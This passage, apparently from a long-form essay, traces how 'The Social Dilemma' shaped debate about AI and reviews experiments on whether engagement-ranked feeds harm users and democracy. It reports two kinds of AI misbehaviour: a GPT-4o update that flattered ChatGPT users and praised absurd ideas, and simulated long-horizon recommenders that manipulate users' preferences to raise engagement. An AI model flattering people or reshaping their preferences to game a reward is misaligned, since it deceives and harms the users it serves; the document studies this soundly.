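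Altman also doesn't mention advertising or the race between companies, the cause that matters most to Harris. His remedy is to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In Rosenstein's terms, this treats the feed as a technical problem. But better engineering will not be enough if any company that lets people stop scrolling will lose them to a rival.

Altman had already made the claim more strongly in a post on X, where he called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". By May 2025, commentators were quoting the post as they argued about GPT-4o, a model that had begun to flatter ChatGPT's users and praise absurd business ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update that caused this. The episode gave the post more force because it involved OpenAI's own product, and a chatbot that learns from users' approval can go wrong in much the same way as a feed that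 learns from their clicks.

Less than four months after the essay, OpenAI launched its own feed, Sora, a social app for AI-generated videos. O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*, reported that the company said at the launch it was worried about "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation". Altman warned of a "degenerate case" in which everyone gets sucked into a junk feed optimised by reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app*, the format nevertheless relied on algorithms that, like TikTok's, optimise for quick reactions. Altman plainly understood the danger, but OpenAI entered the market anyway, as we would expect from Harris's account of the race.

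### How much of this goes back to the film?

Harris and Raskin are the clearest link between the film and the AI debate. They appeared in the film, named their talk after it and told the audience that AI was the same problem again. Their argument predates the film. Harris had already made it in his 2017 lecture, and Orlowski and his team spent roughly their first year following Harris, a friend of Orlowski's, according to TheWrap's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Director on the ‘Underlying Question’ That Drove the Film*. The film mainly gave Harris and Raskin fame, and Wozniak told the audience in his introduction that 100 million people had seen it.

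Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, is the best example of *The Social Dilemma* moving someone who was not already involved. He is a producer of *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas on March 27, 2026. In it, co-director Daniel Roher, who is expecting his first child, looks for someone who can tell him whether AI will turn out well. The crew interviewed more than 40 people, including Altman, ranging from those who fear extinction to those who expect cures for diseases.

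A Den of Geek reporter writes that Kwan's worries about technology took on "an urgent shape" after he saw *The Social Dilemma*. Kwan himself calls social media "sort of like the baby AI" and "our first contact", and says it "funneled" him into the conversation about artificial intelligence. He is talking about social media there, not the film, and he is using Harris's vocabulary.

The producers give a fuller account in the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, with more emphasis on personal contact. Jonathan Wang, another producer, had listened to hundreds of hours of Harris and Raskin during the pandemic, and arranged for them to meet the film-makers. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Harris and Raskin asked the film-makers how much they knew about large language models. Kwan later sent "The AI Dilemma" to Ted Tremper, who also became a producer, and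 explained that a race to intimacy would follow the race for attention. *The Social Dilemma* may have prepared Kwan for this argument, but the talk and the people who gave it were more persuasive.

People interested in AI safety also discussed the film soon after its release. In a 2020 EA Forum thread, they used it to ask whether social media algorithms are an existential risk, a term that covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. The opening post linked to earlier articles on aligning recommender systems. One sceptic, who had not watched the film, thought many of the harms were terrible but fell well short of an existential catastrophe.

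Another contributor argued that anyone who fears powerful optimisers should fear recommender systems, because companies had spent far more money and computing power on them than on GPT-3. This argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now. One reply was that an AGI could do everything a recommender system can and more, so a person can consistently fear AGI without fearing recommender systems. Someone else pointed out that a feed can show any post to any of three billion people, that its owner wants to keep them using it for years, and that early attempts at deception would be hard to detect. None of these arguments depends on the film, which gave people an occasion to apply ideas they already had.

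There is no evidence that the film influenced Altman. He credits no one for the comparison, and he could have taken it from Harris, from using the apps, or from Russell's book, which came out before the film. His essay reached a large audience of its own, which Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) puts at nearly 600,000 readers.

Harris makes much larger claims for the film's effect on the public. In an interview reported by Netflix Junkie's *The Next ‘Social Dilemma’?* (2026), he said that 150 million people had seen it and that it had done more than anything else to change "the total public pressure on the whole system". He also thinks it contributed to bans on social media for children under 16 in several countries. The Center for Humane Technology's *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday* presents that week's jury verdicts against Meta and Google, over addictive design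 and child safety, as evidence that people can still change the course of AI. Raskin had testified in one of the trials.

These claims concern pressure on social media companies, and Harris is not a neutral judge of the film because he appears in it. To find out whether the film changed people's views of AI, researchers would have to compare viewers with similar people who had not seen it, ideally before and after. In the reported remarks, Harris cites no such study and names no politician who came to worry about AI because of the film.

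The precedent he and Raskin like to cite has better evidence behind it. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, reached about 100 million Americans, and Raskin says they have wanted an equivalent for AI since "The AI Dilemma". As they tell it to the Center for Humane Technology's listeners, Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed", and later described in his memoir how it changed his thinking about nuclear war.

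## Have ranking algorithms been shown to do the harm blamed on them?

Harris and Raskin's charge that humanity lost its first contact with AI combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that ranking by engagement promotes content users don't want, that it changes what users think and feel, and that it has damaged whole societies. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

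### Simulated users

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested Russell's mechanism on simulated users. Each user had a preference, represented as a direction on a circle, and repeatedly picked an item from a list. Preferences drifted towards whatever the user expected to see more of, because it is convenient to like what is available. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, so that a recommender system could get more engagement from them.

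They then trained a one-step system and a long-horizon system on these users. The long-horizon system drove almost everyone's preferences to the same region of the circle, far from where they had started. The one-step system pushed people in the same direction, but less strongly. The long-horizon system had a higher engagement score (7.49 against 5.71) when judged by the users' new preferences. But the items they chose under it were worth about zero (−0.08) by their original preferences, compared with 1.99 under the one-step system.

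The simulation shows that Russell's mechanism works if people change in the way the researchers assumed, but it can't show that real people change that way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will be like that.

Carroll and colleagues also tried a remedy: rewarding the system for choosing items that users would have liked under their original preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. This prevented the most extreme shifts, but engagement fell by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. They call this "slightly lower", but a company that sells advertising would probably not consider the drop small.

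### What users say they want

Two of the same researchers, Carroll and Anca Dragan, also worked on *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of a real feed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

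The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this means the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and people felt worse about that side after reading them.

Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants preferred the chronological list for political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations, but slightly preferred the ranked list for tweets overall, by 0.06. The claim that engagement ranking promotes content users don't want therefore holds for political tweets on Twitter in early 2023, but not for the feed as a whole.

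Milli and colleagues simulated the obvious remedy, which is to rank by what people say they want. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person valued most. The resulting list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, evidently because people were happy to read them, so a feed that follows its users' stated wishes can still be bad for the people they disagree with.

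The audit has limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated each tweet individually instead of scrolling past most of them. The audit measured their reactions right after they read a tweet, so we can't tell from it whether their views of the other side were any different a month later.

### Taking people off a ranked feed

The best-known test of lasting effects took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Academics working with Meta randomly assigned consenting adults to either the usual ranked feed or a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from late September to late December. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both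 platforms.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed on Facebook cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Yet users given this feed did not differ significantly from the comparison group in polarisation, knowledge of the election or political participation. The primer also summarises two companion experiments on Facebook, one that removed reshared posts and one that cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a measurable effect on polarisation.

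These results count against the film's argument, but the main experiment is open to a serious objection because Facebook changed its ranking during it. After the election, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to stop the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent around that time.

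Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Much of that gap may therefore have come from emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues can't say exactly how much, because the timing and effects of most of the changes are not public. The objection is strongest against the misinformation finding. It matters less for polarisation, although the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking, and the usual version might have been more polarising.

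The emergency changes are also evidence that Facebook could make its feed safer when it wanted to. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company later dropped the safeguards for the sake of growth.

### Putting people on one

A more basic problem with taking people off a ranked feed is that, if the feed has already changed their views, switching it off for a few months may not reverse the change.

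In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues studied the effects of switching both to and from a ranked feed. They could do this because X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters of the participants had already been using the ranked feed, and the rest the chronological one.

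Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on political attitudes. Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 55th percentile. For example, about 25 percent of people who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological one. Neither switch affected which party people identified with, or the gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other one (affective polarisation).

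Gauthier and colleagues think the effect went only one way because the ranked feed changed which accounts people followed. It showed people more posts by conservative activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who were new to it started following some of those activists. Switching off the ranking doesn't change whom people follow, so they keep seeing posts from those accounts in a chronological feed. If something similar happens on Facebook, the 2020 experiment would have found little even if years of ranking had changed its participants' politics.

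This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who chose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that also affect how they respond to a ranked one. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they could not adjust for personality. Only 1,206 of their participants had started on the chronological feed, so the main finding comes from a much smaller group than the full sample.

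The worry is that X's feed influenced people's politics without their asking for it, and this would apply equally if the feed had moved them to the left. A move to the right is not a harm in itself, and many people would welcome it. The result is evidence that a feed shifted people's preferences, but it doesn't support the rest of Russell's argument, because the shift may have been a side effect.

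### Changing only the hostile posts

Moving someone to a chronological feed changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only people's exposure to one kind of political post. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feed as it loaded. A large language model looked for political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. For a week, the extension moved such posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

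Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues say these effects are comparable to about three years of change in American society. Most participants didn't notice any difference in their feed, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

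The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The two effects were also oddly similar in size, given that one group saw 91 percent fewer hostile posts and the other only 23 percent more. The researchers measured these feelings the day after the experiment ended, and the effects on anger and sadness had faded by then.

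The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their political opponents, but because the researchers did the reordering, it doesn't show that X's own ranking makes people more hostile. Piccardi and colleagues think this is likely, because political posts got more engagement than other posts. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, but a system that ranks by engagement would promote both. Removing the hostile posts had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how much they shared, although a larger study might find a small drop.

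### Could YouTube have radicalised Ben?

Ben's change in the film is more dramatic than a couple of points on a thermometer. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to it in four experiments with 8,883 people. The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose each of the next ones from four recommendations. For some people, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched, and for others, three did.

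The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Conservatives who received them chose a share of liberal videos that was 12 percentage points smaller. Most effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero, and the few exceptions were no larger than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments could detect persuasion, because the opening video did affect moderates' opinions.

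The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" that Chaslot describes in the film. Liu and colleagues had to build one because their analysis of YouTube's real recommendations found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. They showed some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage and others a sequence that stayed equally extreme. They report no substantial effect on political attitudes here either.

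This is good evidence that YouTube does not radicalise most of its users, but much weaker evidence about someone like Ben. The average participant watched for 23 minutes, whereas Ben has his phone with him all day. The researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, and they began in 2021, two years after YouTube changed its recommendations.

Even a much longer experiment could miss a rare effect. Suppose recommendations radicalise one user in 10,000. A sample of 8,883 people would include about one such person, too few to visibly change the average. But among YouTube's more than 2.1 billion monthly users, there would be about 210,000. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups.

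Both Liu et al. and Milli et al. cite research in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links from other websites. This suggests that recommendations matter less, but some viewers may have subscribed to a channel because YouTube once recommended it. Similarly, X's users kept following activists they had found through the ranked feed.

### Why the results differ

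The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. On both Facebook and X, taking people off a ranked feed left affective polarisation unchanged. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect only when people switched to a ranked feed, and only on opinions about policy and current events, which are probably easier to change than dislike of a political party. Piccardi and colleagues changed that dislike, but they targeted the posts most likely to cause it. Switching to a chronological feed is much less targeted. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and their effects on polarisation may have cancelled out.

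The platforms also differ in how much political content people see. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, one of the companion papers from 2020, found that only a small proportion of what people see on Facebook is explicitly about politics or news. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, about a third of the posts participants saw on X were about politics or social issues, although the researchers had excluded anyone whose feed contained almost none. A ranking system has more opportunity to influence someone's politics if it has more political posts to rank.

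Length of exposure can't by itself explain why the results differ. Longer exposure ought to produce larger effects, yet three months without ranking on Facebook didn't measurably affect polarisation, while one week of reordered posts on X did. Companies also keep changing their software, so a result from X in 2023 may not hold for X today, let alone for TikTok.

### Harm to whole societies

None of these experiments can establish whether ranking has polarised a country, because they compare people who live in the same society and read posts by the same politicians and journalists. If a newspaper starts writing angrier headlines because ranked feeds reward them, someone with a chronological feed will see those headlines too. Both groups are worse off, but the experiment shows no difference between them. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Facebook experiment, which was not designed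 to detect changes in what people post.

To detect such an effect, researchers would have to change the ranking for entire towns or countries and compare them with others. In some experiments, researchers have instead paid people to leave a platform. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. But people who leave Facebook also lose its groups, its advertising and their friends' posts, so the result can't be attributed to ranking. The largest claims by Russell and Harris, about fascism and the breakdown of democracy, go far beyond what researchers have tested.

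The film's evidence on teenage mental health has a similar weakness. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt presents figures showing that self-harm and suicide among American girls began to rise sharply around 2010 or 2011, and links this to social media on phones. The trend alone can't show whether social media or something else that changed in those years was responsible, let alone whether ranking was. Girls can compare themselves with classmates or receive cruel messages late at night on an app that shows the newest posts first. Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016, several years after the rise began, though Facebook was ranking posts earlier. The experiments on feeds don't settle the question for teenagers either. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on well-being, but their participants were about 50 years old on average, and the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter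 recruited only adults.

The courts have not decided the question either. CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026) reported that Meta reached a $17 billion settlement on August 26, 2026, which also requires it to add child-safety measures to its platforms. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives the sum as a maximum. The agreement resolved claims by 47 states, 29 of which had first sued in 2023. The states alleged that Meta had used its platforms to "entice, engage and ultimately ensnare" young people and had misled the public about the risks.

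The settlement does not establish that the allegations were true, because it spared the court from having to decide, and a company may settle to avoid the risk of a worse verdict. The case also went beyond ranking. The states accused Meta of illegally collecting personal data from children under 13, which it could have done with any kind of feed.
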